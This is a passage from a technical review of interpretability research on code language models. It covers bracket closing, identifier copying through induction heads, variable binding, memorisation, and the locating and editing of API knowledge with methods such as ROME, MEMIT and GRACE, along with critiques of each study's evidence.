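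A neuron can pass for at most two counts. Its response m only scales a fixed value vector v, so a token's score from this neuron is m·(v·w_t). A positive m ranks the tokens in a fixed order and a negative m reverses it, so only the first and last of the four bracket tokens can ever score highest. The zeros in the paper's columns for three and four counts therefore follow from the arithmetic and are not a finding about training.

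In CodeLlama, a head is more flexible than a neuron because it can write any combination of 128 directions, enough to favour a different token for each count. It also has about 2.1 million weights, while a neuron has 12,288. Comparing one head with one neuron is therefore weak evidence about heads and neurons as groups, because a few neurons with different value vectors could together cover all four counts.

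Rai and colleagues also measured how selective the components are. They counted a component as promoting a token if the token's score is at least half of the component's highest score for any token. Among the prompts that need a token, recall is the share on which the component promotes it. Precision is the share of its promotions that are correct. A component that promotes `))` on every prompt would have 100% recall for that token but 50% precision, because half of the prompts in each test needed it.

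Most components had low precision and recall, a few had high recall, and none had high precision. The paper calls this noisy promotion. Components tend to promote wrong counts along with the right one, and the correct answer emerges from the sum of many small biases toward it.

### RASteer

If reliable components are present but outweighed by others, strengthening them should correct the errors. RASteer, the method that Rai and colleagues propose, ranks components by the number of bracket counts for which they pass, then by F1 score within each group. It multiplies the outputs of the top components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on separate prompts. It does this at every position and for every count, because the number of brackets a user's program will need isn't known in advance.

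GPT-2 XL went from 0% to about 100% on three brackets when RASteer amplified five heads, and ten heads were enough for four brackets as well. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every count except GPT-2 Small on four brackets, an exception for which the paper has no explanation. Amplifying neurons alone did little or nothing, particularly in the smaller models. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying 60 neurons had no effect on three brackets, but those neurons hold only about 192,000 weights, against two million in the five heads, so this comparison is also unequal.

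The results support the idea that the errors don't come from a missing ability, but they fit the division into sound and faulty components less well. GPT-2 XL has only four sound heads, so at least six of its ten amplified heads had failed the test for soundness. RASteer also amplifies components but never turns them down. Turning down a head like L27H24, as Miller and colleagues suggested for future work, would test more directly whether faulty components cause the errors.

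The similarity of the prompts is another reason for caution. For each count, the 350 training prompts and 150 test prompts differ only in the three-digit number, so a test set is close to a single prompt repeated 150 times. This would explain why accuracy jumps between 0% and 100%, and why GPT-2 XL scored 0% on three brackets while the much smaller GPT-2 Medium scored 93%. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the effect.

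Side effects on ordinary programming were small. With 20 heads amplified, CodeLlama solved 49 of the 164 HumanEval problems instead of 50, Pythia solved 18 instead of 17, and Llama 2 solved 28 instead of 19. Amplifying up to 60 heads lowered CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores by 1 to 1.5 points. The method also improved some arithmetic, raising Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35%, but Llama 3 8B gained only two points on addition.

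Rai and colleagues compared RASteer with a search for heads that matter anywhere in the computation. They replaced each head's activation with its value on a prompt that needed a different count, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. In GPT-2 Medium, when they added five of the heads found this way, at positions before the last, to RASteer's ten, accuracy fell from about 100% to 4%. Amplifying a head can evidently reduce accuracy even when the answer depends on that head.

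The search also found that all of CodeLlama's feed-forward layers, together with five heads at particular positions, recovered 97% of the right token's score on three brackets. Because testing the neurons would have taken too much computing time, the search kept every feed-forward layer, so the result shows that few heads are needed but not how many neurons are.

### Counting the brackets and choosing the token

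The architecture lets a feed-forward layer read only its own position, so at the end of `print(str(1` it depends on attention for the number of open brackets. Feed-forward layers at earlier positions can still do some of the counting, by processing what attention has already brought to those positions.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, provide causal evidence that feed-forward layers help close brackets. They tested Pythia-1B on closing strings with four types of bracket, such as `( [ ] ( ) )`. The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, not on how many are open. The model's accuracy was only moderate, at 61.4%.

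They located the directions in the residual stream that encode the open brackets, and those that separate the four closing tokens. Then they removed these directions from the outputs of chosen components:

| Directions removed | Removed from | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open brackets | Five feed-forward layers and three heads, layers 1–5 | −46.6 |
| Open brackets | Feed-forward layer 3 alone | −18.7 |
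| Closing tokens | 11 heads and four feed-forward layers | −22.1 |
| Closing tokens | Feed-forward layer 11 alone | −8.4 |
| Closing tokens | Head 1 of layer 14 alone | −8.2 |
| Closing tokens | Feed-forward layer 13, 14 or 15 alone | +2.5 to +2.8 |

Removing random directions caused a drop of at most 3 points. Ji and colleagues interpret feed-forward layer 11 as the step that maps the required bracket type to its closing token. The experiment supports the idea that feed-forward layers contribute to that step, but one attention head mattered just as much. The last three feed-forward layers worked against the right answer, as some late feed-forward layers did in CodeLlama.

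For round brackets, attention may similarly supply the count, which feed-forward weights then translate into `))` or `)))`. This inference fits the positive feed-forward contributions in CodeLlama, neurons like L19N11, and the feed-forward subcomponents that helped Bushnaq and colleagues' small model choose `>`. But no one has shown that the translation in CodeLlama happens in feed-forward weights. The attention head L30H0 alone ranks the four tokens almost perfectly, so its output weights must hold a version of the translation.

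Attention can also both track nesting depth and choose the closing token, as a small model shows. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most of their weights set to zero, so that people could trace the remaining connections. One model had to choose between `]` and `]]` at the end of a list. An attention head in layer 2 averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and this average represents the nesting depth. A head in layer 4 responds only if the average exceeds a threshold, and then makes `]]` more likely. This description leaves out 48 feed-forward neurons with a smaller role.

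Averaging should make the model miscount brackets in longer lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 100 tokens give 0.02, which may fall below the threshold. When Gao and colleagues made nested lists longer, the model started to close them with `]` instead of `]]`. Ordinary models of similar ability, with no weights forced to zero, made the same mistake. This suggests that they also count by averaging, but a shared error is weaker evidence than a traced circuit, and it doesn't show which weights in those models turn the average into a token.

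## Identifiers: copied from the file or recalled from training

The tokens that close a bracket are few and the same in every program, but a name can be any word the programmer thought of. A model can recall the right name from training or copy it from earlier in the file. Python programmers almost always write `self` after `def __init__(`, though the language doesn't require it, so a model that produces `self` in the first method of a file must have learned the convention in training. But if a file contains `zorb_count = 0` and later the unfinished name `zorb`, the model can only get `_count` from the earlier line.

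In a constructor with a parameter called `name`, the line `self.name =` usually continues with `name`. The model could copy that name from the parameter list or guess it from programmers' habits, so experiments on copying usually use random names, which the model cannot recall from training.

### Copying with two attention heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe attention heads that continue a sequence of the form [A][B] … [A] with [B]. For `zorb_count`, with the tokens `zorb` and `_count`, this takes two heads in different layers:

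1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the first `_count` attends to the token before it and adds information about `zorb` to the vector at `_count`.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second `zorb` computes a query that matches positions preceded by `zorb`. It therefore attends to the first `_count`.
3. The induction head's value and output matrices turn the vector at that position into one that raises the score of the token `_count`.

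The weights of the two heads store a procedure that works for names the model has never seen, and nothing about `zorb_count` itself. The procedure doesn't need a feed-forward layer.

Olsson and colleagues present strong causal evidence about induction heads in small models that consist only of attention layers, but their evidence for larger models with feed-forward layers is correlational. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* notes that induction heads emerge in large transformers at about the same time as a sharp change in the training loss.

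In code, the token `self` followed by a dot may occur fifty times in a file, with a different name after it each time. An induction head that matches only the preceding token would attend to all of these names, so the model needs further information to choose among them.

### Argument names in docstrings

In the winter of 2022–23, interpretability researchers traced how a small model makes such a choice. The model has four layers and no feed-forward layers. It was trained on 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python code.

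The task concerns docstrings, the texts that document Python functions. Suppose a function takes the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and its docstring already has lines for `:param load` and `:param size`. After the third `:param`, the model should write `files`. With random words as argument names, it did so about 75% of the time. The researchers then added more names to the function definition, so that counting lines would no longer give the right answer. Accuracy fell to 56%, while guessing would give 17%.

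To find the heads responsible, they changed one or more words in the prompt, recorded what each head produced, and inserted these outputs one at a time into the run on the original prompt. A head mattered if the swap lowered the score of the right name. The heads they found combine two pieces of information (head 1.4 is head 4 of layer 1, counting from 0):

- In the function definition, heads 1.4 and 2.0 carry information about `size` by way of the comma to the next argument. The vector at `files` then encodes that `size` came before it.
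- In the docstring, head 1.4 acts as an induction head. At the third `:param`, it attends to the word that followed the previous one and brings back information about `size`.
- Heads 3.0 and 3.6 look for the argument that came after `size` in the definition and copy it.

The name `load` also follows a `:param`, so head 1.4 has to attend more to the more recent line. Head 0.4 seems to supply the position information for this.

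As a final check, the researchers kept a few heads intact and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from altered prompts.

| Heads left intact | Right argument name |
|---|---|
| All | 56% |
| The five named above, plus 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2 | 42% |
| The same eight and 1.0 | 48% |
| The same nine, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

Eight heads thus account for most of the gain over guessing. Removing two other heads improved the full model, so those two worked against the right answer, as some components did in the bracket experiments.

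This model has to store everything it learned about Python in its attention weights and token tables, including the convention that an argument name follows `:param`. The researchers encountered this knowledge when they replaced `param` with `arg`, a change that was supposed to be neutral. Head 0.2, the previous-token head, attends differently at `param` than at ordinary words, and it also treats `self` differently from variable names. So attention can hold some knowledge of conventions as well as the procedure for copying.

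It is less clear how ordinary models divide this work. A similar attention-only model with three layers could not do the task, but a three-layer model with feed-forward layers could. The feed-forward layers may help with copying, or the smaller attention-only model may have had too little capacity or training data. The four-layer model shows only that attention can do the task alone. Adhikari (2026) shows the same with a smaller model in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. That model had one layer and two heads, and after training only on picking the right one of two people's names in a sentence, it did so with perfect accuracy.

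### Following a chain of assignments

Copying a name is not enough to know what it stands for. After `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, the value of `z` is 8, but no line contains both `z` and 8. Programming languages use variable binding to associate each name with a value.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on 450,000 programs of this kind. Each program had 16 assignments and ended with a line such as `#z:`, after which the model had to give the value of `z`. Finding the value took one to four steps, and other chains of assignments served as distractors. The model had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and it included feed-forward layers.

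For the first 800 training steps, the model had learned only that the answer was a digit, and it scored about 12%. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it learned to answer with the number on the first line, or on the second if there was one. This shortcut often worked because long chains tend to start near the top of these programs. Much later, accuracy rose again and ended above 99.9% on new programs, regardless of chain length. A model can evidently get more than half of such questions right without following any variables, which is a reason to be careful with accuracy scores on real code.

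To see how the final model follows a chain, Wu and colleagues changed the number at its start, for instance from 8 to 3, and ran the altered program. They then copied single vectors from this run into the run on the original program and checked whether the answer changed to 3. In most programs, the number moved along the chain, from the 8 to the `b` in `q = b`, then to the `q` in `z = q`, and finally to the last line. Head 6.5 was mainly responsible for the first step and heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 for the next two, and three heads in the last layer brought the number to the position of the answer. But when the answer was on the first line and the chain had more than one step, the number went straight to the end in layer 1, so the model had kept its old shortcut and built the general method on top of it.

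The value here exists only in activations, and the weights hold the procedure for moving it. Intervening on heads shows which ones carry the number, but not what the feed-forward layers do with it at each position it reaches. The programs are also far simpler than real ones, with single letters as names, single digits as values, and no functions. North and colleagues found heads that carry a variable's declared type to its later uses, which is the best sign that larger models do something similar.

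### What attention maps show

Researchers can also study how a model relates the parts of a program by comparing the model's attention weights with the relations in the program's syntax tree. Each attention head has one weight for each pair of tokens.

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study of this kind, in which Yao Wan and colleagues (2022) counted two tokens as connected if the attention weight between them was above 0.3. They found that most of these connections matched relations in the syntax tree. Anand and colleagues show that this threshold discards more than 99.5% of the attention weights. The heads that match best often attend only to the next token, which is nearly always syntactically related to the current one, so they miss most other relations.

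They lowered the threshold to 0.05 and examined 3,000 Python functions in models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They also separated identifiers from syntactic tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets. They took the head that best fitted the program in each layer. These heads captured 30% to 40% of the syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow relations, which link a variable to the variables its value comes from.

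Anand and colleagues conclude that models fail to encode relations between syntactic tokens and identifiers, such as the one between `if` and the variable it tests. They base this on the number of connections one would have to add or delete to turn an attention head's map into the graph of the program. This number rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2 when they included these relations in the graph, and they argue that it would have fallen if the map had contained them.

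This argument proves less than they claim. Adding relations to the graph changes the number as follows:

change = (added relations missing from the map) − (added relations present in the map)

If a head captures four of ten added relations, the number still rises by 6 − 4 = 2, so a rise shows only that the head misses more than half of them. The comparison also uses one head per layer, but a model could spread these relations over several heads. Larger models may do this more, so their low scores are weak evidence that they represent code worse than small models do.

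A further problem is that in models like CodeGen, `if` can't attend to the variable after it, so the information would have to flow from `if` to the variable.

Anand and colleagues also tested vectors from the last layer. They clustered the vectors of token pairs and used the clusters to predict how the two tokens in new pairs were related. The table gives accuracy for each label in GraphCodeBERT, which reads the text on both sides of a token, and in a version of CodeGen with 3.7 billion parameters.

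| Pair of tokens | Relation | GraphCodeBERT | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identifiers | No data flow | 71% | 63% |
| Two identifiers | One takes its value from the other | 94% | 86% |
| Two identifiers | One is computed from the other | 93% | 92% |
| Keyword and identifier | In the same small construct | 86% | 83% |
| Keyword and identifier | Not in the same small construct | 75% | 77% |
| Keyword and identifier | Two steps apart in the syntax tree | 79% | 68% |
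| Keyword and identifier | Four steps apart | 52% | 54% |
| Keyword and identifier | Six steps apart | 49% | 60% |

They read the last rows as a failure to distinguish kinds of identifiers, because a function's name, its parameters and its default parameters lie at different distances from `def`. But there were five possible distances, so an accuracy of about 50% is well above the 20% expected from guessing. And the last layer of a model like CodeGen mostly serves to choose the next token, so its middle layers might do better.

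The vectors seem to represent data flow between identifiers fairly well, which fits the evidence that attention carries values between them. But attention maps can't show where a model stores information about names, since a head that attends from one `count` to another could be passing on the variable's value, type or spelling.

### Keywords come before names

If names take more work than keywords, a model should settle on them at a later layer. Two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology examined this with the tuned lens. The plain logit lens can give nonsense if early layers represent information differently from the last one. The tuned lens therefore first translates the vector:

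TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(h·A + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Researchers train them to bring the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, without changing the model.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on User and Language Defined Elements* (Mekkes, 2023) applied the tuned lens to a 24-layer, 400-million-parameter PolyCoder model. The model predicted about 200,000 tokens in each of six languages, two of which, Julia and Kotlin, were not among its training languages. For each correct prediction, Mekkes recorded the first layer at which the lens gave the right token and kept giving it in every later layer. On average, this was layer 6 for keywords, operators and punctuation, and layer 8 for all other tokens. The two-layer gap appeared in all six languages.

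The later group, "everything else", includes names from standard libraries, such as `print`, and any piece of a longer name. It therefore mixes names the model copied with names it recalled, so the result doesn't show which kind takes longer. Splitting the group by whether the name had already appeared in the file would help separate them. The averages also leave out tokens the model got wrong, which probably include many of the hardest names.

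The second thesis, Keeler's *A Cross-Lingual Evaluation of CodeGen's Performance in Code Completion* (2023), didn't separate names from keywords but found large differences between individual tokens. In Java files, a 20-layer CodeGen model always first predicted `s` correctly at layer 0 and `Column` at layers 12 to 14. Across all tokens, the first correct prediction came at an average layer between 5.5 and 6.1, depending on the language.

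These depths are surprisingly low compared with Haider and colleagues' agreement curves for a larger PolyCoder, which rose steeply only near the top, perhaps because those curves describe single layers, while the tuned lens reads the whole residual stream and has learned to anticipate later layers. An early vector may therefore contain enough information to identify a name long before the model turns it into a prediction. The two-layer gap is consistent with copying by induction heads, which needs at least two attention layers, but recalling a name from a library might take just as long if attention first has to retrieve the library's name.

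### Where memorised text sits

Recall from training is harder to study in isolation, because patterns in real text let a model guess. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) avoids this problem by training models on random sequences of 100 binary digits. No rule predicts the next digit, so a model can get it right consistently only by storing the sequence.

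For their main test, Nguyen and colleagues trained models with one attention layer and a feed-forward part on one set of sequences for 40,000 steps, then on a new set for another 40,000. The final models had forgotten the first set. The researchers then combined the attention weights from the end of training with the feed-forward weights saved before the switch, without further training. This hybrid predicted the old sequences with above-chance accuracy, so the old sequences must have left something specific in the feed-forward weights that the new attention weights could still use.

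This is close to the weight-swapping experiment that would show where a model stores numpy's function names. But Nguyen and colleagues moved the whole three-layer feed-forward part, so the result doesn't show what single neurons store. They also don't report the reverse swap, which would combine old attention weights with new feed-forward weights. If that hybrid did as well, the attention weights would hold part of the sequences too.

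Other tests support the division of labour that Nguyen and colleagues propose, in which attention represents the sequence so far and feed-forward layers store how it continues. A linear classifier could identify new sequences with more than 80% accuracy from the attention outputs, but with less than 50% from the feed-forward outputs. Models also learned a second set of sequences faster than the first, which suggests that they reused what attention had learned. When the attention weights were set to zero throughout training, the models failed to learn the sequences at all, so the feed-forward layers could not store a sequence without attention.

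A model might memorise library names differently from random digits, because a name like `np.array` appears in thousands of different training files and describes what the function does. Nguyen and colleagues say experiments with partly structured data would be needed to find out whether memorisation works the same way when the model can also learn general patterns.

Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, studied real memorised text in larger models. They looked at email addresses that GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller GPT-Neo models could reproduce from their training data. To compare attention and feed-forward layers, they measured how far each layer's output o points in the direction of the final vector x:

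contribution = (o·x) / |x|²

If x is (4, 3) and o is (2, 1), the contribution is 11/25, or 0.44. Attention and feed-forward layers contributed about equally in the first 20 layers, and feed-forward layers contributed more in the layers above. The paper gives the model as GPT-J in one place and GPT-Neo 2.7B in another, so it isn't clear which one the result describes.

The measure also doesn't isolate the email address, so a feed-forward layer that adds the same large component to every input would score highly even if it stored no addresses. The logit difference used for brackets would be a stricter measure. Ruzzetti and colleagues removed no layers in this comparison, so it doesn't show which layers the model needs.

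Their extraction tests are more informative about how such text is stored. Given the 200 tokens that came before an address in the training data, GPT-J reproduced 537 of 3,333 addresses. Given only the person's name in one of four standard phrases, it reproduced at most 68. The model seems to have memorised passages more than facts about people. It may have copied some of the 537 rather than recalled them, since email threads often repeat an address and the address may already have appeared in those 200 tokens.

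The licence notice at the top of a code file has the same wording in thousands of repositories, and a model could recall it much as GPT-J recalls an email. Findings about memorised emails probably apply less well to the call `np.array`, which follows very different lines in different files.

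## Rewriting API knowledge in the weights

PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, has deprecated the function `torch.svd` in favour of `torch.linalg.svd`. A model trained on older code may still write the old name. If a few feed-forward weights store this preference, it should be possible to replace it by changing them. The model should then write the new name both in the program used for the edit and in other programs that need the function, and it should call all other functions as before. This is a harder test of location than masking the numpy keys, because an edit has to add the new name as well as remove the old one.

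Researchers developed most editing methods on facts about people and places and later applied them to code.

### Causal tracing

The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" should continue with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the internal vectors this answer depends on. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the researchers save every internal vector.
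2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved vector, at one position and layer, and let the model continue from there.

The score of the restored vector is its indirect effect:

IE = P(Seattle, corrupted with one vector restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

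*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 for a similar prompt about the Space Needle. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.4, that vector's indirect effect would be about 0.4.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. At the last token of the subject, restoring a feed-forward output to its noise-free value recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention output. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They hypothesised that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention later copies it to the last position.

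### ROME's update

To test this, Meng and colleagues developed ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which changes a single feed-forward layer. They treat the layer's output matrix W as a memory that turns one vector into another:

W·k = v

Here k contains the responses of all the layer's neurons at one token, and v is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. "Key" now means this pattern of responses across the whole layer, whereas earlier it meant the input weights of one neuron.

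To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a new pair, k\* and v\*. The key k\* is the layer's response pattern at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. A gradient search then finds v\*, the output that would make the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises changes in what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The update is

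W′ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − W·k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how strongly the neurons respond, alone and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other pattern k, the output moves in the same direction by a fraction r of that change:

r = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

Suppose a layer has two neurons, k\* = (1, 1), and the neurons' responses to ordinary text are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 4 and 1. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1). An input that activates only the first neuron receives 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the change, and one that activates only the second receives 80%. Without C, both would receive half. The update puts most of the change on the neuron that ordinary text activates less.

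Meng and colleagues made 2,000 false edits of this kind, one at a time, in GPT-J. The new answer became more likely than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more likely than the false one in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before the edit. These tests were easier for ROME than the later ones by Niu and colleagues, which used synonyms and reversed statements.

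### MEMIT, PMET and GRACE

ROME writes one fact into one layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) traces MEMIT's ability to write many facts to a small mathematical change. ROME requires the layer to output exactly v\* for k\*, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error, which yields a formula for a whole batch of pairs. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports that it handles 100 times as many edits as other methods.

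PMET argues that the target vector in ROME and MEMIT mixes in information from attention. It therefore optimises the attention and feed-forward outputs separately and writes only the feed-forward part into the weights. It also argues that attention holds general procedures for extracting knowledge, which an edit does not need to change.

GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged and attaches a list of key-value pairs to one layer. When the layer's vector for a new input falls within a set distance of a stored key, GRACE replaces the vector with the paired value. Otherwise the model runs as before. GRACE's results don't show where the old knowledge was stored, but they are a useful comparison with ROME, because a failure that both methods share can't come from choosing the wrong weights.

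### Changing keys or changing values

ROME changes the output matrix, which holds the neurons' values in the older sense. One could instead change the neurons' keys. To replace `torch.svd` with `torch.linalg.svd`, for example, one could change the value of a neuron that promotes `svd`, or change the key of a neuron that already promotes `linalg` so that it also responds after `torch.`.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the two options in *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-Forward Layers*. They used ordinary gradient training for both, because the layer's nonlinear function prevents ROME's formula from updating the keys. Every edit in this table worked on its own prompt, so only the other two scores are shown, in percent.

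| Model and edit | Weights changed | Success on rewordings | Other facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one fact | Values | 71.0 | 68.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, one fact | Keys | 83.8 | 66.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, ten facts | Values | 45.5 | 66.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, ten facts | Keys | 57.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-J, one fact | Values | 98.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-J, one fact | Keys | 98.4 | 28.9 |

Editing keys worked better than editing values in five of the six comparisons. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to change when a neuron responds than to find it a new output vector. But the editing method seems to matter more than the choice of matrix. Gradient training of GPT-J's values preserved only 6% of the other facts, while ROME, which changes the same kind of matrix by formula, preserved 79% in Meng and colleagues' test on the same dataset. The two tests used different samples and settings, but these differences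 are hardly enough to explain the gap.

Editing the keys and editing the values both installed the new answer, so the success of either edit can't show that the old answer depended on the part that was edited.

### Where a fact is found and where it can be changed

Hase and colleagues found the same problem with layers. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. Edits did not work best at the layers with the largest tracing effect, as they should have if a fact were easiest to change where the model stores it.

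Hase and colleagues found that tracing effects barely predicted how well an edit would work. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved, then used regression to predict the score. The number of the edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

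These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. The high scores also mean that an edit can succeed at almost any layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add, and that many layers could store a given fact although only some happen to do so.

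Hase and colleagues also tested edits that more closely resembled tracing. They erased facts, strengthened them, and made the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which is nearly the situation in the restored run. Even then, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in edit success than the layer number did. Meng and colleagues had reported that edits worked best in the middle layers, where tracing effects are largest, but they compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, which is a stricter test of whether tracing locates a particular fact.

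Their experiments covered short English statements, two general models and feed-forward layers only, so a function call may behave differently.

### Invented API changes

The first benchmarks for editing code models could misjudge whether an edit had succeeded. In CLMEEval, from 2025, Xiaopeng Li and colleagues scored edited models by how closely their output matched a reference text, which can penalise correct code written another way. CodeUpdateArena, by Zeyu Leo Liu and colleagues, uses tasks that a language model wrote around updated functions, such as `numpy.argsort` with an invented `reverse` parameter. Training models on the updates with LoRA raised the share of solved tasks by at most 6%. CREME, also from 2025, edits selected layers to make code models more robust and counts solved tasks, but a program can solve a task without calling the updated function.

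Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, a study from November 2025 that they revised in 2026, tried to avoid these problems. They invented changes to 140 functions from Python's standard library and built-in functions, so that no model could have seen the new versions in training. They made five kinds of change:

- renaming a function (`tuple` became `create_tuple`)
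- adding an optional argument (`all` gained `strict`)
- adding a required argument (`heappush` gained `log`)
- reordering arguments (`isinstance(x, int)` became `isinstance(int, x)`)
- changing the result (`max` returned the largest value together with its position)

A modified Python environment enforced the new versions. The benchmark has 2,040 tasks, each pairing one of 1,875 programming problems with a function that its reference solution calls. Chhetri and colleagues used 469 tasks to make the edits, 647 to test new uses of the changed functions, and 924 to test functions they had not changed. The models were CodeLlama, CodeQwen1.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters. The score is Pass@5, the share of problems solved in at least one of five attempts.

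The table shows how far Pass@5 fell from its starting value of 1.00, averaged over the three models. In the last two columns, edits accumulated in the same model. Fine-tuning here means training one matrix with a limit on how far each weight may move. A-GRACE improves how GRACE matches new inputs to stored keys, and MALMEN trains a second network to predict the weight changes.

| Method | What it changes | New uses, one edit | Unrelated tasks, one edit | New uses, many edits | Unrelated tasks, many edits |
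|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Nothing (adds a memory) | −0.34 | −0.11 | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| A-GRACE | Nothing (adds a memory) | −0.36 | −0.12 | −0.78 | −0.68 |
| Fine-tuning | Feed-forward output matrix, layer 21 | −0.34 | −0.13 | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| MALMEN | Output matrices, last five layers | −0.49 | −0.34 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| PMET | Feed-forward layers 4–8 | −0.59 | −0.42 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| ROME | Feed-forward layer 5 | −0.61 | −0.48 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
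| MEMIT | Feed-forward layers 4–8 | −0.64 | −0.51 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

After a single ROME or MEMIT edit, the models could no longer solve about half of the unrelated problems. If the edited weights stored the old version of a function, they must also have stored a great deal else, or the update was much larger than necessary.

The starting value of 1.00 suggests that Chhetri and colleagues kept only problems that the unedited model had solved. A model that tries the same problems again will fail some of them by chance. This could account for part of GRACE's loss on unrelated tasks, since GRACE does not change the model's weights.

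The study also gives no score for an unedited model on the changed functions, which would be the natural baseline for new uses. GRACE, A-GRACE and fine-tuning lost almost the same amount on new uses, and their scores were within 0.03 of each other in every model. The scores would be this similar if all three methods had mostly left the model unchanged, and the model solved problems by avoiding the changed function or by calling `all` in the old way, which still works.

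Chhetri and colleagues also separated programs that no longer compile from programs that compile and then fail. They write Pass@5 as a product, P = C·Q, where C is the share of problems with at least one compiling program and Q is the share of those that the model solved. The part of a fall that comes from compilation is

φ = (C₁ − C₀)·(Q₀ + Q₁)/2

with 0 for the unedited and 1 for the edited model. After a ROME edit, CodeLlama had C = 0.66 and P = 0.35 on new uses, so Q was 0.53. Compilation then accounts for 0.26 of the 0.65 fall. Averaged over the three models, its share was between 43% and 60% on new uses for every method, but only 6% to 40% on unrelated tasks. Chhetri and colleagues conclude that editing makes models write structurally broken code for the changed functions. But their compilation check also rejects calls that don't fit the new version of a function. Many of these failures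 could therefore be well-formed programs that still call the function in the old way.

### Workarounds and accumulated edits

After the change to `max`, a model can still find the largest number with `sorted(nums)[-1]`. Chhetri and colleagues counted such workarounds separately from solutions that used the changed function, and included only problems on which the unedited model had called that function. Fine-tuned CodeLlama solved 40% of these problems, 17% with the changed function and 23% without it. With GRACE, it solved 13% with the changed function and 28% without it. Across all three models, both GRACE and fine-tuning produced solutions that used the changed function on 13% to 19% of problems.

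They also wrote a small test that rules out workarounds, with five changed functions, such as `os.getpid`, and ten problems that require them. Before editing, the three models solved four, seven and eight problems. After editing, no model solved more than two with any method, and none solved any with MEMIT. Ten problems are too few to rank the methods, but the result is consistent with the low adoption rates.

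When edits accumulated, ROME, MEMIT, PMET and MALMEN ended at or near zero on everything. After PMET edits, CodeQwen repeated `def` without spaces, which Python accepts as a single long name, so the output compiled but then failed. Similar damage occurs outside code. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's score on neighbouring facts fell steadily as MEMIT successively edited 2,000 facts about the world.

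### Deprecated calls in real libraries

In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (November 2025), Lin, Yu and colleagues studied real API changes. They started from 145 known pairs of deprecated and current functions in eight Python libraries, including PyTorch and numpy, and collected 65,596 functions from GitHub that call a current one. They cut each function off just before the call and asked three small code models to continue it. They kept a prompt only if the model wrote the deprecated call in all three attempts, which left 905 to 1,401 prompts per model, covering 71 to 76 functions.

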